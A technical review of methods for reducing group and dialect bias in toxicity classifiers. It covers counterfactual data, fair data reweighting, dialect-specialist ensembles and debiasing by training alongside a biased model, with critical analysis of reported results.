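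The forest receives only the 34 scores, not the text, so it can react to the word "gay" only through the scores that the word produces. The company therefore doesn't have to guess which group a message mentions, as it would with separate thresholds for each group. But if a harmless question about Judaism and a veiled insult produce the same 34 scores, the forest must treat them alike, however its developers train it.

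Such a model takes little compute to train. Sturman and colleagues report that it has around a thousand parameters, compared with billions in a guard model. Developers can also correct a large model directly, but this takes much more compute. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) reports that fairness methods for ordinary classifiers remain effective when adapted to language models that classify text from a prompt. The ensemble saves compute only during training, because in use every text still has to pass through all three source classifiers.

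### Bias passed on by the source classifiers

In their conference slides, Sturman and colleagues give examples of Detoxify's bias. "Lucas is a wonderful asian man" scored 0.00036, and the same sentence with "black" in place of "asian" scored 0.19. A question about what "the black kid" got for his birthday scored 0.23.

The first version of the ensemble, called the baseline, combined three classifiers and inherited this kind of bias. Most of its hate score came from two inputs, the sensitive topic score (39%) and the identity attack score (32.5%). On harmless text, identity attack scores were disproportionately high for texts about Black people, and sensitive topic scores were higher for texts about Black and white people. The baseline's hate scores were higher for the same two groups.

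### Counterfactual data written by a language model

To find and correct such differences, Sturman and colleagues needed sets of texts that differ only in the group they mention. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* that the usual word lists and templates produce simple texts that ignore grammar and context. Sturman's team used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to write new texts and rewrite existing ones.

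The new texts were requests to a chatbot. The team specified a placeholder for the group's name, a persona, and a format such as a podcast sketch, a cookie policy or an employee manual. Harmful requests had to break a stated policy, while harmless ones covered topics such as recipes, travel, hobbies and humour. The existing texts came from OpenAI's moderation dataset, which the team relabelled under its own policy. In these texts, PaLM 2 could change related details as well as the group's name, so a Muslim friend who went to a mosque could become a Hindu friend who went to a temple.

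Each rewritten text kept the label of the original. That is reasonable for a call to kill Muslims, which is still hateful when rewritten to be about Buddhists, but a sentence that insults one group through a stereotype may make little sense about another. The team therefore had a second language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, correct the rewritten texts. They measured how similar each text was to its corrected version and reviewed the least similar ones by hand. For example, they removed a question about how to find "a cool straight bar". It was rewritten from a harmless question about LGBTQ+ bars, but looking for a straight bar could imply a wish to exclude people.

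They removed 43 of about 16,000 texts, or 0.3%. This low figure may reflect a lenient check as much as good data. Google DeepMind's *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation Dataset*, the public release of the data, includes the instructions given to Gemini. These cover correcting grammar and context, but not judging whether the label still fits. "That's so straight", which inherited a toxic label from the insult it was copied from, could easily pass because its grammar is fine.

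Some corrections also made the texts harder to compare. Gemini changed a request to describe the "religious beliefs" of atheism into one about its "philosophical underpinnings", so that text differed from the versions about Christianity and Islam in more than the group it mentioned. One of the example rewrites shown to PaLM 2 replaced "heterosexual" with "straight", which changes the word but not the group.

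### Two passes of training

The team trained and corrected the ensemble in four steps:

1. They trained the baseline on the original training texts, without counterfactuals.
2. They ran it on separate validation data and calculated the sliced average (SA), or mean score, for each subgroup's harmless texts and for its harmful texts.
3. They expanded the training set so that each text about one subgroup had versions about the others in the same category, and resampled it with fair data reweighting (FDW).
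4. They trained a new forest of the same design on the result.

If every subgroup has counterfactual versions of the same texts, a difference between their SAs probably comes from the group and not from harder subject matter. Subgroups can still have equal SAs when the classifier treats versions of individual texts differently. If one sentence scores 0.2 higher in its Muslim version than in its Christian version, and another scores 0.2 higher in its Christian version, the differences cancel out in the averages but raise the average counterfactual variance (ACV).

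FDW sets the probability of drawing a text from subgroup *i* with the formula

p*ᵢ* = exp(β × L*ᵢ*) / Σ exp(β × L*ⱼ*),

where the sum runs over all the subgroups. For harmless texts, L is the SA. For harmful texts, it is 1 − SA. L is therefore high when the baseline scores a subgroup's harmless texts too high or its harmful texts too low. The setting β controls how strongly the sampling favours the subgroups with the largest errors.

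Suppose the harmless texts about three subgroups have SAs of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The table shows what share of the new sample each subgroup would get.

| SA on harmless text | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 38.5% | 82.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 31.5% | 11.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 30.0% | 6.7% | under 0.01% |

The shares depend only on the differences between the averages. If all three SAs were 0.2 higher, the shares would stay the same, even though the baseline would over-flag far more text.

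FDW adds two samples to the training set, one of harmless texts and one of harmful texts. Each sample is as large as the original training set and can include the same text more than once. The original texts keep a weight of 1, and the added texts get a weight of λ, which developers set separately for harmless and harmful texts.

Suppose a training set of 6,000 texts has 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful texts about each of the three subgroups. At β = 10, FDW draws about 4,930 harmless texts about the first subgroup. If λ is 0.5, the total weight of that subgroup's harmless texts rises from 1,000 to about 3,460, while the totals for the other two subgroups rise to about 1,330 and 1,200.

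Now suppose one leaf in the forest contains 30 hateful texts and 20 harmless ones about the first subgroup, so its score is 0.60. After resampling, each harmless text counts about 3.5 times. If FDW draws hateful texts evenly, also with a λ of 0.5, each hateful text counts twice, and the leaf's score falls to 0.46. But a poor choice of λ can make over-flagging worse. If the λ for harmless texts is only 0.01, they gain almost no weight while the hateful ones still count double, and the score rises to 0.74.

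### The origin of the reweighting rule

Sturman and colleagues credit FDW to Awasthi, Cortes and colleagues (2020), but that paper, *Beyond Individual and Group Fairness*, gives algorithms that choose among fairness criteria and don't resample training data. It considers a company that receives complaints about several kinds of unfairness and can't fix them all, because fixing one may bring back another. For example, equalising false positive rates might lead to complaints that scores no longer mean the same thing for each group. Each fix and each unresolved complaint has a cost, and the algorithms decide what to fix and when. Awasthi and colleagues test them on simulated data.

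FDW seems to have developed as a practical tool at Google. Schmitz's *Fair Data (Re)weighting* outlines a project, mentored by Awasthi, to write tutorials for FDW and compare it with MinDiff. Sturman and colleagues describe a version in their appendix in enough detail for other developers to use it.

The formula closely resembles the weight update in group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO). If GroupDRO started with equal weights and updated them only once, it would produce the same shares as FDW. But GroupDRO updates the weights throughout training, using training errors that can vanish when a network memorises its data. FDW avoids this problem by setting the weights once, from validation data. It also works with decision trees, whose training doesn't minimise a loss to which developers could add a penalty such as MinDiff.

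A more elaborate alternative, *FORML* (2022), learns the weights by optimising fairness and accuracy directly. In image recognition tests, it improved results for the worst-served group without reducing overall performance.

### Results for hate and violence

Sturman and colleagues report fairness results for only two of the ensemble's four outputs. Their main performance measure is the area under the precision–recall curve (AU-PRC). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The AU-PRC summarises precision over all levels of recall, so it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, and it equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

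| Change | Hate | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| ACV, compared with the baseline | −66.2% | −61.9% |
| AU-PRC on the original test set, compared with the baseline | −1.8% | −0.1% |
| AU-PRC on the counterfactual test set, compared with the baseline | +13.9% | +12.8% |
| AU-PRC compared with the best source classifier | +32.4% | +57.2% |

The paper's text gives the gains on the counterfactual test set as 13.71% and 10.99%, which doesn't match its table. The slides by Sturman and colleagues use the table's figures. The discrepancy is under two percentage points and doesn't affect the overall result.

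If all the gaps between scores shrank by the same proportion, these ACV reductions mean the gaps became about 42% smaller for hate and 38% smaller for violence. That is still a substantial improvement for a small loss of performance on the original test set.

The AU-PRC depends only on how texts rank, so it would not have changed if the second version had just halved all the scores. The change in AU-PRC therefore suggests that retraining did more than shrink every score.

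In examples the team chose to illustrate successes, scores also moved in both directions. The hate score of a harmless comment about the low pay of transgender people fell from 0.59 to 0.09. The score rose from 0.11 to 0.94 for a request for a letter threatening a Latino person with violence, and from 0.12 to 0.86 for a request for a guide to spreading hateful propaganda about Black people. At a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have missed both harmful requests.

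After retraining, the forest also relied less on the identity attack and sensitive topic scores and more on inputs that differed less between subgroups. This fits the intended mechanism, since the reweighted data contained many harmless texts that scored high on those two inputs, which made high scores weaker evidence of hate.

### Sensitivity to the settings

Sturman and colleagues also varied λ while keeping the other settings fixed. The changes in ACV are presumably relative to the baseline, though the paper doesn't specify this.

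| λ | ACV on harmless texts, varying their λ | ACV on harmful texts, varying their λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +2,044.5% | +116.1% |
| 0.02 | not tested | +101.9% |
| 0.03 | not tested | +95.9% |
| 0.04 | not tested | +90.5% |
| 0.05 | +849.6% | +81.6% |
| 0.10 | +387.6% | not tested |
| 0.50 | −8.5% | not tested |
| 1.00 | −29.5% | not tested |

The table shows that a higher λ improves fairness, as they say, but eight of the ten settings would have made the ensemble less consistent than the baseline. At the lowest setting for harmless texts, ACV was more than 21 times the baseline's. The invented leaf suggests this happens because giving more weight to harmful examples but not harmless ones raises the scores of harmless texts, probably most for the groups whose texts the source classifiers already score higher.

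All five settings for harmful texts increased ACV. The highest λ tested on these texts was 0.05, so larger values might have reduced it, as they did for harmless texts. The headline reductions of 66.2% and 61.9% don't distinguish harmless from harmful texts, so they don't show whether the final ensemble treated abuse of different groups more consistently. The best result in the table, a 29.5% reduction, is less than half the headline figure for hate, so the final model must have used a combination of settings that the table doesn't include.

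The team measured how β affects the largest gap between the SAs of harmful texts about heterosexual and non-heterosexual people. The gap fell from 0.122 at β = 1 to 0.118 at 10 and 0.074 at 50, then hardly changed, reaching 0.070 at 500. The benefit levels off because FDW already draws almost entirely from the worse subgroup at β = 50, so a higher β can't change much. Under the formula, if two subgroups differ by 0.12, FDW is 3.3 times as likely to draw the worse one at β = 10 and about 400 times as likely at β = 50.

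A very high β could also leave very little of the sample for a subgroup that is nearly as badly off as the worst one. At β = 500, a subgroup with an SA of 0.29 would get less than 1% of the sample if another had 0.30. The β test compared only two subgroups, so it couldn't reveal this problem.

### What produced the gain

The baseline was also an ensemble, with the same three source classifiers and the same kind of forest as the "fairness-aware ensemble" in the title. The fairness gain therefore came from the two things that changed, the counterfactual training data and the reweighting. The paper doesn't test these changes separately. A forest trained on the counterfactual data without FDW would have shown how much the reweighting added. The low values of λ in the table don't provide that comparison, because the other sample kept its weight.

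Earlier experiments don't settle the question either. Garg and colleagues found that counterfactual augmentation barely changed the score gap. In *Not Safe for All*, adding about 20 dialect examples helped much more than changing the training method.

The ensemble may still have contributed indirectly. A forest with 34 inputs can shift its reliance from biased scores to less biased ones, which a correction to a single score cannot do. The team could have tested this by applying the same data and reweighting to a forest that used only one source classifier.

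The same comparison would have put the gains over the best source classifier in context. Unlike the source classifiers, the forest learned from texts labelled under the test's policy. Detoxify, for example, scores threats but not graphic violence. Some of the 32.4% and 57.2% gains must come from learning the policy, and the paper can't show how much comes from combining classifiers.

### How far the results carry over

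The training and test data came from the same sources, and PaLM 2 wrote the counterfactuals for both. Unlike the baseline, the second version had trained on such counterfactuals, which probably explains part of its 13.9% and 12.8% gains on the counterfactual test set. The paper doesn't state whether all versions of a text stayed on the same side of the train-test split. If they didn't, the forest could have trained on a sentence about Hindus and been tested on nearly the same sentence about Buddhists.

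The harmless requests that PaLM 2 wrote were about mostly uncontroversial topics such as food and travel. They help detect whether a classifier penalizes text for naming a group, but they include few of the harder cases, such as counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. The test covers race, religion, gender identity and sexual orientation. There are no fairness results for disability, age, caste or immigration status, which the team's definition of hate also covers.

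The results also can't show whether the ensemble over-flags African American English (AAE), because rewriting a text to mention another group doesn't change its dialect. In principle, developers could treat dialects as subgroups in FDW, but they would need reliably labeled texts in each dialect.

All the main results are percentage changes. A 66.2% reduction could mean that ACV fell from about 0.03 to 0.01, which might affect many decisions, or from about 0.0003 to 0.0001, which would affect very few. The paper gives no false positive rates by group, and no ranges from repeated training runs, though random forests vary from one run to the next. A company couldn't work out from these figures how many harmless messages it would stop blocking.

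Sturman and colleagues acknowledge several limits. If every input that helps to predict a harm is similarly biased, the forest can't be both fair and accurate, and someone would have to correct the source classifiers. Improving scores for harmless text may worsen them for harmful text. The study used only English, and the language models that wrote the data have biases of their own. Developers may also need to retrain the ensemble after a major update to a source classifier. Customers of commercial services could have to do this regularly, because the providers decide when to update.

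They also expect the ensemble to become fairer if its source classifiers do. That seems likely in many cases, but Dwork and Ilvento's work on combined classifiers shows that combining fair classifiers doesn't guarantee a fair result. A customer would have to measure the ensemble's fairness again after each update.

### Replication and later combinations of guard models

No independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. An exact one would be impossible outside the company because two of the source classifiers are proprietary. A partial one is feasible because Google DeepMind has published 2,402 original texts and 15,874 counterfactual versions, with labels for all four harms and 18 subgroups. A researcher could run several public classifiers on these texts, train a forest on their scores, and test the counterfactual data and FDW separately.

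Guard models would be an obvious source today, and there are good reasons to combine them. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 of them on 79,331 texts, and even the best, Qwen Guard, missed 16.0% of the harmful ones. The benchmark treats missed harm as more serious than over-flagging. A developer who chose models on that basis, and flagged any text that one of them flagged, would probably block more harmless text about the groups these models already over-flag. Guard models may also suit a forest less well than older classifiers if their scores cluster near 0 and 1, because such scores contain less information than 34 graded ones.

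The best-developed system for combining guard models aims to reduce mistakes overall rather than unequal false positives. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) trained three guard models, or "experts", and designed an algorithm that chooses among them as texts arrive. One expert learned to treat ambiguous texts as unsafe, and another learned to treat them as safe. The stricter expert did better on the team's own test data, while the more lenient one did better on a public set of chatbot conversations. The algorithm learns from feedback, for example from human reviewers, and gradually favours the expert that makes fewer mistakes.

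Ghosh and colleagues measure the algorithm by its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the expert that turns out to be best. After *T* texts with *K* experts, the expected regret is at most proportional to √(*T* log *K*). Because this grows more slowly than *T*, the average regret per text approaches zero. The guarantee covers adapting to new policies and attacks but doesn't protect small groups. Suppose 2% of harmless texts are about one group. Expert 1 wrongly flags 40% of those and 5% of the rest, while expert 2 wrongly flags 7% of both. Expert 1 has the lower overall FPR, at 5.7%, so if the experts were equally good at catching harm, the algorithm would eventually give expert 1 more weight. FDW would instead increase the weight of the group that expert 1 wrongly flags more often.

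Before combining guard models, a developer could use the method in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) to check whether they make similar decisions about the same groups. The paper runs a set of filters and guard models on 308,308 sentences, measures how often each pair agrees beyond chance, and compares how often each one flags sentences about different identity groups. The developer would still need labels to find out which flags are mistakes.

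*When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid both retraining and ensembles. It uses two fairness indicators to detect texts whose toxicity a language model is likely to judge inconsistently between groups, then uses further prompts to refine those judgements. On benchmark datasets, this reduced differences between groups while keeping the predictions stable. The method requires a model that accepts instructions, so it wouldn't help a customer who receives only scores, the situation Sturman and colleagues designed their ensemble for.

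## Ensembles built to correct dialect bias

Researchers have tried two kinds of ensemble to correct the over-flagging of African American English (AAE), a problem that Sturman and colleagues' counterfactual texts can't address. One adds a classifier specialised for AAE, whose output can override the main classifier's. The other pairs the main classifier with a deliberately biased one during training and discards the biased one before use.

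### A specialist that reviews flags

Halevy and colleagues built an ensemble that handles each tweet in up to three steps:

1. A general classifier, based on the language model BERT, decides whether the tweet is toxic. If not, the tweet stays up.
2. If the general classifier flags the tweet, a dialect detector estimates the probability that it is AAE. If the estimate is below 60%, the flag stands.
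3. If the estimate is 60% or more, a specialist classifier makes the final decision.

To build the specialist, they first trained BERT to fill in missing words in unlabelled AAE tweets, so it would learn how people ordinarily use the dialect. They then trained it to detect toxicity, using only the AAE tweets from the general classifier's training data.

The specialist sees only tweets that the general classifier has already flagged, so it can remove flags but never add them. Compared with the same general classifier on its own, the ensemble's false positive rate (FPR) can't rise and its false negative rate (FNR) can't fall. For AAE tweets,

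new FPR = old FPR × (1 − *r* × *c*),

where *r* is the share of wrongly flagged tweets that the detector sends to the specialist, and *c* is the share of those that the specialist clears. If the old FPR is 30%, the detector sends on 64% and the specialist clears half, the new FPR is about 20%. The same process works against harmful tweets. If the general classifier misses 10% of them, and the specialist wrongly clears a tenth of those it receives, the FNR rises to about 16%.

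A specialist that cleared tweets at random would also lower the false positive rate. A lower rate is therefore weak evidence that the specialist classifies African American English (AAE) tweets accurately, unless the specialist clears harmless tweets much more often than harmful ones.

### Results as rates and as tweets

Halevy and colleagues tested the ensemble on the Davidson dataset, the Founta dataset and two combined collections, one labelled for toxicity in general and one for hate only. They compared it with BERT alone and with two ways of correcting a single classifier. MinDiff penalises differences between groups' scores. Explanation regularisation estimates how much certain words add to a score and penalises the classifier for relying on them.

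The table gives the FPR and then the FNR on AAE tweets, as percentages averaged over ten training runs. Explanation regularisation had two versions, SOC and OC. The table shows results for OC on the Founta dataset and for SOC on the others.

| Method | Davidson | Founta | Combined, toxic | Combined, hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 30.8 / 0.2 | 22.9 / 0.1 | 30.0 / 0.8 | 3.5 / 52.4 |
| Explanation regularisation | 24.6 / 0.2 | 20.6 / 0.6 | 31.9 / 1.0 | 3.7 / 64.5 |
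| MinDiff | 74.6 / 0.3 | 8.2 / 52.6 | 36.2 / 63.7 | 60.0 / 40.0 |
| Ensemble with specialist | 26.2 / 0.4 | 18.3 / 1.6 | 27.7 / 1.6 | 0.8 / 79.5 |

The ensemble had a lower FPR than BERT alone on all four datasets, and its overall accuracy stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of BERT's. Explanation regularisation did slightly better on the Davidson dataset. MinDiff's results look more like failed training than a fair test of the method, because its averages and spread on the hate data are possible only if it flagged every AAE tweet in six of the ten runs and none in the other four.

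The improvements look much smaller when counted in tweets. The Davidson test set had 502 AAE tweets, but annotators had labelled only about 13 of them harmless. The next table converts the rates into average mistakes per run. Its counts for the combined collections are estimates from the dataset sizes and reported rates.

| Test set | Harmless AAE tweets | Wrongly flagged: BERT, ensemble | Harmful AAE tweets | Missed: BERT, ensemble |
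|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 13 | 4.0, 3.4 | 489 | 1.0, 2.0 |
| Founta | 17 | 3.9, 3.1 | 100 | 0.1, 1.6 |
| Combined, toxic | 26 | 7.8, 7.2 | 590 | 4.7, 9.4 |
| Combined, hate | 560 | 20, 4 | 50 | 26, 40 |

On the first three test sets, the ensemble wrongly flagged fewer tweets than BERT, but the difference was less than one tweet. Halevy and colleagues acknowledge that the Davidson dataset has too few harmless AAE tweets to support a conclusion about false positives. A stricter cut-off for counting a tweet as AAE would have made the shortage worse, because at 80% only seven AAE tweets remained in the Founta test set.

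Even these small differences may not come from the specialist. The ensemble never changes a decision about a tweet that the detector classes as Standard American English, so its error rates on those tweets should match the general classifier's. But on the Davidson dataset, the FPR for Standard American English was 10.8% with BERT alone and 12.1% with the ensemble. The general classifier inside the ensemble must therefore have differed from the BERT model in the comparison.

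The effect was much larger on the hate data. The ensemble wrongly flagged about 15 fewer harmless AAE tweets but missed about 14 more hateful ones. Before the correction, AAE tweets were 1.2 times as likely as Standard American English tweets to be flagged, and afterwards they were less than half as likely. Halevy and colleagues say that the ensemble introduced a bias in favour of AAE on this data.

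The specialist's training data probably explains why the results differ so much. Annotators labelled nearly all the AAE tweets in the Davidson dataset toxic, so a specialist trained on them would confirm almost every flag. In the hate data, only 8% of AAE tweets had the hate label, so a specialist would clear most of the flags. In both cases, its decisions could be reflecting the share of harmful labels in its training data instead of distinguishing abuse from ordinary AAE.

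### Misses that may be wrong labels

Halevy and colleagues argue that a higher FNR on AAE may be a good sign. If annotators wrongly labelled harmless AAE tweets toxic, a classifier that overcomes this bias will label those tweets non-toxic, and each one will count as a false negative.

To check this, they read all 17 AAE tweets that the ensemble misclassified in one run and concluded that the annotators had mislabeled six of them (35.3%). Five of those were among the ten supposed false negatives, including a tweet about eating cottage cheese three times a day. The sixth was a supposed false positive that insulted someone over a mental health condition.

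This supports their argument that the standard figures understate the ensemble's benefit, but with only 17 tweets, the true share of wrong labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 59%. The researchers also knew the ensemble's decisions when they judged the labels, which could have influenced their judgments. The 17 tweets seem to come from the combined toxicity data, so they can't show whether the 14 additional misses on the hate data were really hateful.

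Three of the ten misses were real abuse in tweets that the detector had wrongly identified as AAE. The general classifier had correctly flagged two of them, but the specialist cleared both. One told its target to commit suicide and contained slurs against Haitian, Black and gay people. The other used mock dialect spellings to sneer at Black people. The third was full of altered spellings, which its author may have used to avoid detection. Anyone who learned how the system worked could imitate AAE to get a more lenient decision.

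### How reliable the dialect detector is

The detector is the census-based model that most research on AAE tweets uses, from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). They trained it on 59.2 million tweets sent by 2.8 million users in the United States in 2013, using census areas that typically have 600 to 3,000 residents.

The model has four vocabularies, one each for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian populations, and learns them by repeatedly assigning every word in every tweet to one of the four. The chance that it assigns a word to vocabulary *k* is proportional to

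(how common the word is in *k*) × (number of other words in the tweet assigned to *k* + 10 × *πₖ*),

where *πₖ* is group *k*'s share of the population where the user tweets. If the share of Black residents is 20%, the location counts as much as two words. Six other words from the Black-aligned vocabulary would outweigh it, so the model can recognise AAE from users in mostly white areas.

Blodgett and colleagues checked the result against what linguists know about AAE. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common among users the model aligned with Black populations as among those it aligned with white ones. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were more typical of the Black-aligned vocabulary. The exception, "brotha", seemed to have entered general use.

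These tests show that the model picks up real features of AAE, but not how often it labels individual tweets correctly. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth, 2024) measured this on equal numbers of AAE and other tweets. The model found 64% of the AAE tweets and wrongly labeled 23% of the others as AAE. A newer language model trained on the same data found 74% and wrongly labeled 19%. Both were scored against the dataset's automatic labels, so these results don't show how well the models' labels match the judgments of people who speak AAE.

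Such errors matter more when AAE is rare. Suppose a general classifier flags 1,000 tweets, of which 100 are AAE. At its error rates, the older detector would send the specialist 64 of the AAE tweets and 207 of the other 900. About three quarters of the tweets the specialist judged would be in a dialect it wasn't trained on, and 36 AAE tweets would never reach it.

The detector's age is another weakness because online slang changes quickly, but researchers still rely on the detector. *How AI Fails* (2025), which describes a teaching tool about dialect bias, took its 10,000 AAE examples from the 2013 tweets. Blodgett and colleagues also left out retweets when they built the model, but six of the 17 tweets in Halevy and colleagues' error analysis were retweets. A retweet's wording may be weak evidence about the person who shared it.

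### Training alongside a biased model

An ensemble can also influence how a classifier learns and then disappear. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a model that can use only a known bias, such as the association between AAE and toxic labels. They then train the main model together with it, adjusting only the main model, and combine the two predictions with the formula

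combined prediction = softmax(log *p* + *g*(*x*) × log *b*).

Here *p* contains the main model's probabilities for each label, *b* contains the biased model's, and *g*(*x*) controls how much the biased model counts for text *x*. Softmax rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose *g* is 1, the biased model gives an AAE tweet a 90% probability of being toxic, and the main model gives it 50%. The combined probability is then 90%. If the tweet is labeled toxic, the combined prediction is off by only 0.1, so training hardly changes the main model. If the tweet is labeled harmless, the prediction is off by 0.9, so training lowers the main model's score sharply. Trained alone, the main model would be off by 0.5 in either case. In the ensemble, the main model therefore learns little from the many AAE tweets labeled toxic and a lot from the few labeled harmless. Developers use only the main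 model after training, so they don't need a dialect detector in operation.

If *g* is always 1, the main model can overcorrect. Clark and colleagues showed this with a task that had three possible answers and an added clue suggesting one of them. The clue was usually right in training but random in the test. A model that ignored it would have given the suggested answer a 33% probability on average. In the test, the main model gave that answer 22.5%, because it had learned to cancel out the biased model. The same overcorrection could make harmful tweets in AAE score too low.

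Letting the model learn *g* for each text raised the figure to 34.5%, close to the ideal. But the main model can then learn the bias itself and set *g* to zero, so that the biased model has no effect. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty when the biased model's contribution is too even across the possible answers. They chose the penalty's strength using the test data, which probably inflates that version's results somewhat. On a test of answering questions about pictures, their approach improved accuracy by 12 points, compared with three for earlier work.

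### Weak results on dialect

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) applied the method to the Founta dataset. Their biased model's only input was the dialect detector's probabilities for each tweet. They compared the method with data filtering, which keeps only the third of the training tweets that are hardest for a classifier to learn, and with changing some of the labels.

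They also ran each classifier on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race. Those tweets had no toxicity labels, so the last three columns compare flag rates rather than FPRs.

| Training | FPR on AAE | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.84% | 12.61% | 7.24% | 1.74 |
| With a biased model | 16.07% | 12.55% | 7.50% | 1.67 |
| Random third of the data | 16.67% | 13.24% | 8.28% | 1.60 |
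| Hardest third of the data | 13.71% | 11.67% | 6.36% | 1.84 |
| Changed labels | 12.69% | 10.60% | 6.93% | 1.53 |

Training with a biased model lowered the FPR on AAE by less than one percentage point. The ratio between Black and white authors also fell slightly, but mainly because the classifier flagged more tweets by white authors. Training on a random third of the data reduced the ratio more, even though random selection isn't designed to reduce bias. Training on the hardest third lowered the FPR on AAE much more but increased the ratio between authors, so a lower FPR on AAE doesn't guarantee that Black users benefit.

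The same method had a much larger effect on tweets containing swear words. When the biased model's only input was how often each tweet used swear words, the FPR on these tweets fell from 64.7% to 43.7%. But accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and the FPR on harmless tweets that mention minority groups rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. Swear words help to identify abuse, so a classifier that learns to ignore them loses useful evidence.

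The dialect version may have done so little because much of the bias comes from particular words. Davidson and colleagues found that a few common words accounted for much of the gap between dialects. A biased model whose only input is an overall dialect probability can't represent the effect of each word, so training still pushes the main model to learn those effects.

### Changing the labels

Changing the labels worked best in this comparison. Zhou and colleagues assumed that an AAE tweet and its translation into white-aligned English should have the same label. They gave the language model GPT-3 four example translations and had it translate the AAE tweets with toxic labels. If a classifier labeled the translation harmless, they relabeled the original tweet as harmless too. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%.

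For example, a tweet complaining about bad texters ended "don't be mad if I forget about yo ass", which GPT-3 translated as "forget about you". The translation means the same thing and is harmless, so the original's toxic label was probably wrong. But a translation can also remove a real insult, and the method would then label abuse as harmless. The researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% on average. If that rate holds, about 150 of the 954 changed labels were mistakes.

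Zhou and colleagues present this as a demonstration and strongly warn against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE. Newer language models still require caution. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on texts with the same content in AAE and standard English, and found that, overall, the models reproduced racial stereotypes.

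Labels from people who speak AAE would be better for retraining. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) had African American annotators fluent in the dialect judge the emotions in tweets. Measured against their judgments, a popular emotion classifier wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and 60% of those with many AAE features. A similar set of toxicity labels would let developers train a specialist on better data and check whether it is right when it disagrees with older labels.

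### Methods that don't route by dialect

Some methods use dialect only during training. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect abuse while discouraging it from using signs of AAE. They report that this substantially reduced the FPR on AAE, but Zhou and colleagues call the improvement in fairness small.

Spliethöver and colleagues did almost the opposite and trained a classifier to recognise AAE as a side task, hoping it would learn to separate dialect from abuse. They also tried training it on several related tasks at once, such as detecting whether a post is lewd or targets a group. The table shows the false positive rate for offensiveness.

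| Training | AAE | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness only | 37.2% | 19.0% |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4% | 19.3% |
| Five questions about bias | 33.1% | 18.1% |
| Five questions about bias, and dialect | 35.3% | 18.9% |

Learning about dialect helped a little when the classifier had only one other task. But the best result came from training on the five questions without dialect, and even then the FPR on AAE was almost twice as high as on other texts. The researchers conclude that modelling dialect makes classifiers fairer, which holds for some of their comparisons but not for this one.

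Newer work has mostly moved to language models and to languages other than English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) trained models to give the same personality ratings to the people who wrote paired tweets in AAE and standard English. Training reduced one model's refusals, those of Llama-3.1-8B, from 42% to 5.5% of AAE requests and from 39% to 2.9% of standard English ones. But the AAE refusal rate rose from 1.1 to 1.9 times the standard English rate. Because the task was rating people, the result doesn't show how the method would affect toxicity scores.

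*Itgan at NADI 2026 shared task* (2026) describes an Arabic speech recognition system with a specialist model for each of eight countries' dialects. If every recording had gone to the right specialist, the average word error rate would have fallen by 1.9 percentage points. Routing with a simple dialect detector achieved 44% of that gain. For Jordanian Arabic, where the detector was right only 57.5% of the time, routing increased the error rate from 48.7% to 49.5%. Merging all the specialists into one model achieved only 13% of the possible gain, so separate specialists can be worthwhile if the detector is accurate enough.

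### Whether to treat inferred AAE differently

Part of the dispute over routing concerns race. Halevy and colleagues say AAE can serve as a proxy for racial identity when a user's race is unknown. In *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, Field, Waseem and colleagues (2021) object to treating race as a fixed label that researchers can read from data, and point out that Blodgett's dataset is "explicitly not intended to infer race". Blodgett co-wrote the survey, and the original dataset paper had also cautioned against equating AAE with race.

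The detector also identifies race poorly in practice. *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* (2021) cites a test in which the detector identified African American users with an AUC of 0.729, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers made additional checks on the users it had identified, but not on those it had missed.

A routing system, however, only needs an estimate of whether a text is in AAE, not of the writer's race, and it can discard that estimate after each decision. The privacy risk is much greater if a platform stores the estimates for each account, because they would become a record of users' probable race.

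Routing, like separate thresholds, is open to the objection that a fair system should apply the same rules to everyone. *To Split or Not to Split* (2020) notes that treating similar people differently because of a sensitive characteristic can be illegal in hiring but legal and ethical in health care. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) develops methods for training a separate classifier for each group but leaves open whether anyone should use them.

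In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) reply that methods which use group membership only in training often treat groups differently anyway. In their simulated hiring data, men had more work experience and so got more of the jobs. They trained a classifier to hire men and women at similar rates without giving it anyone's sex as an input. It learned to favour long hair, which helped some long-haired men and led to the rejection of some short-haired women who would otherwise have been hired. A toxicity classifier could similarly become more lenient towards text with the most conspicuous AAE spellings and do little for people who write in AAE but seldom use those spellings.

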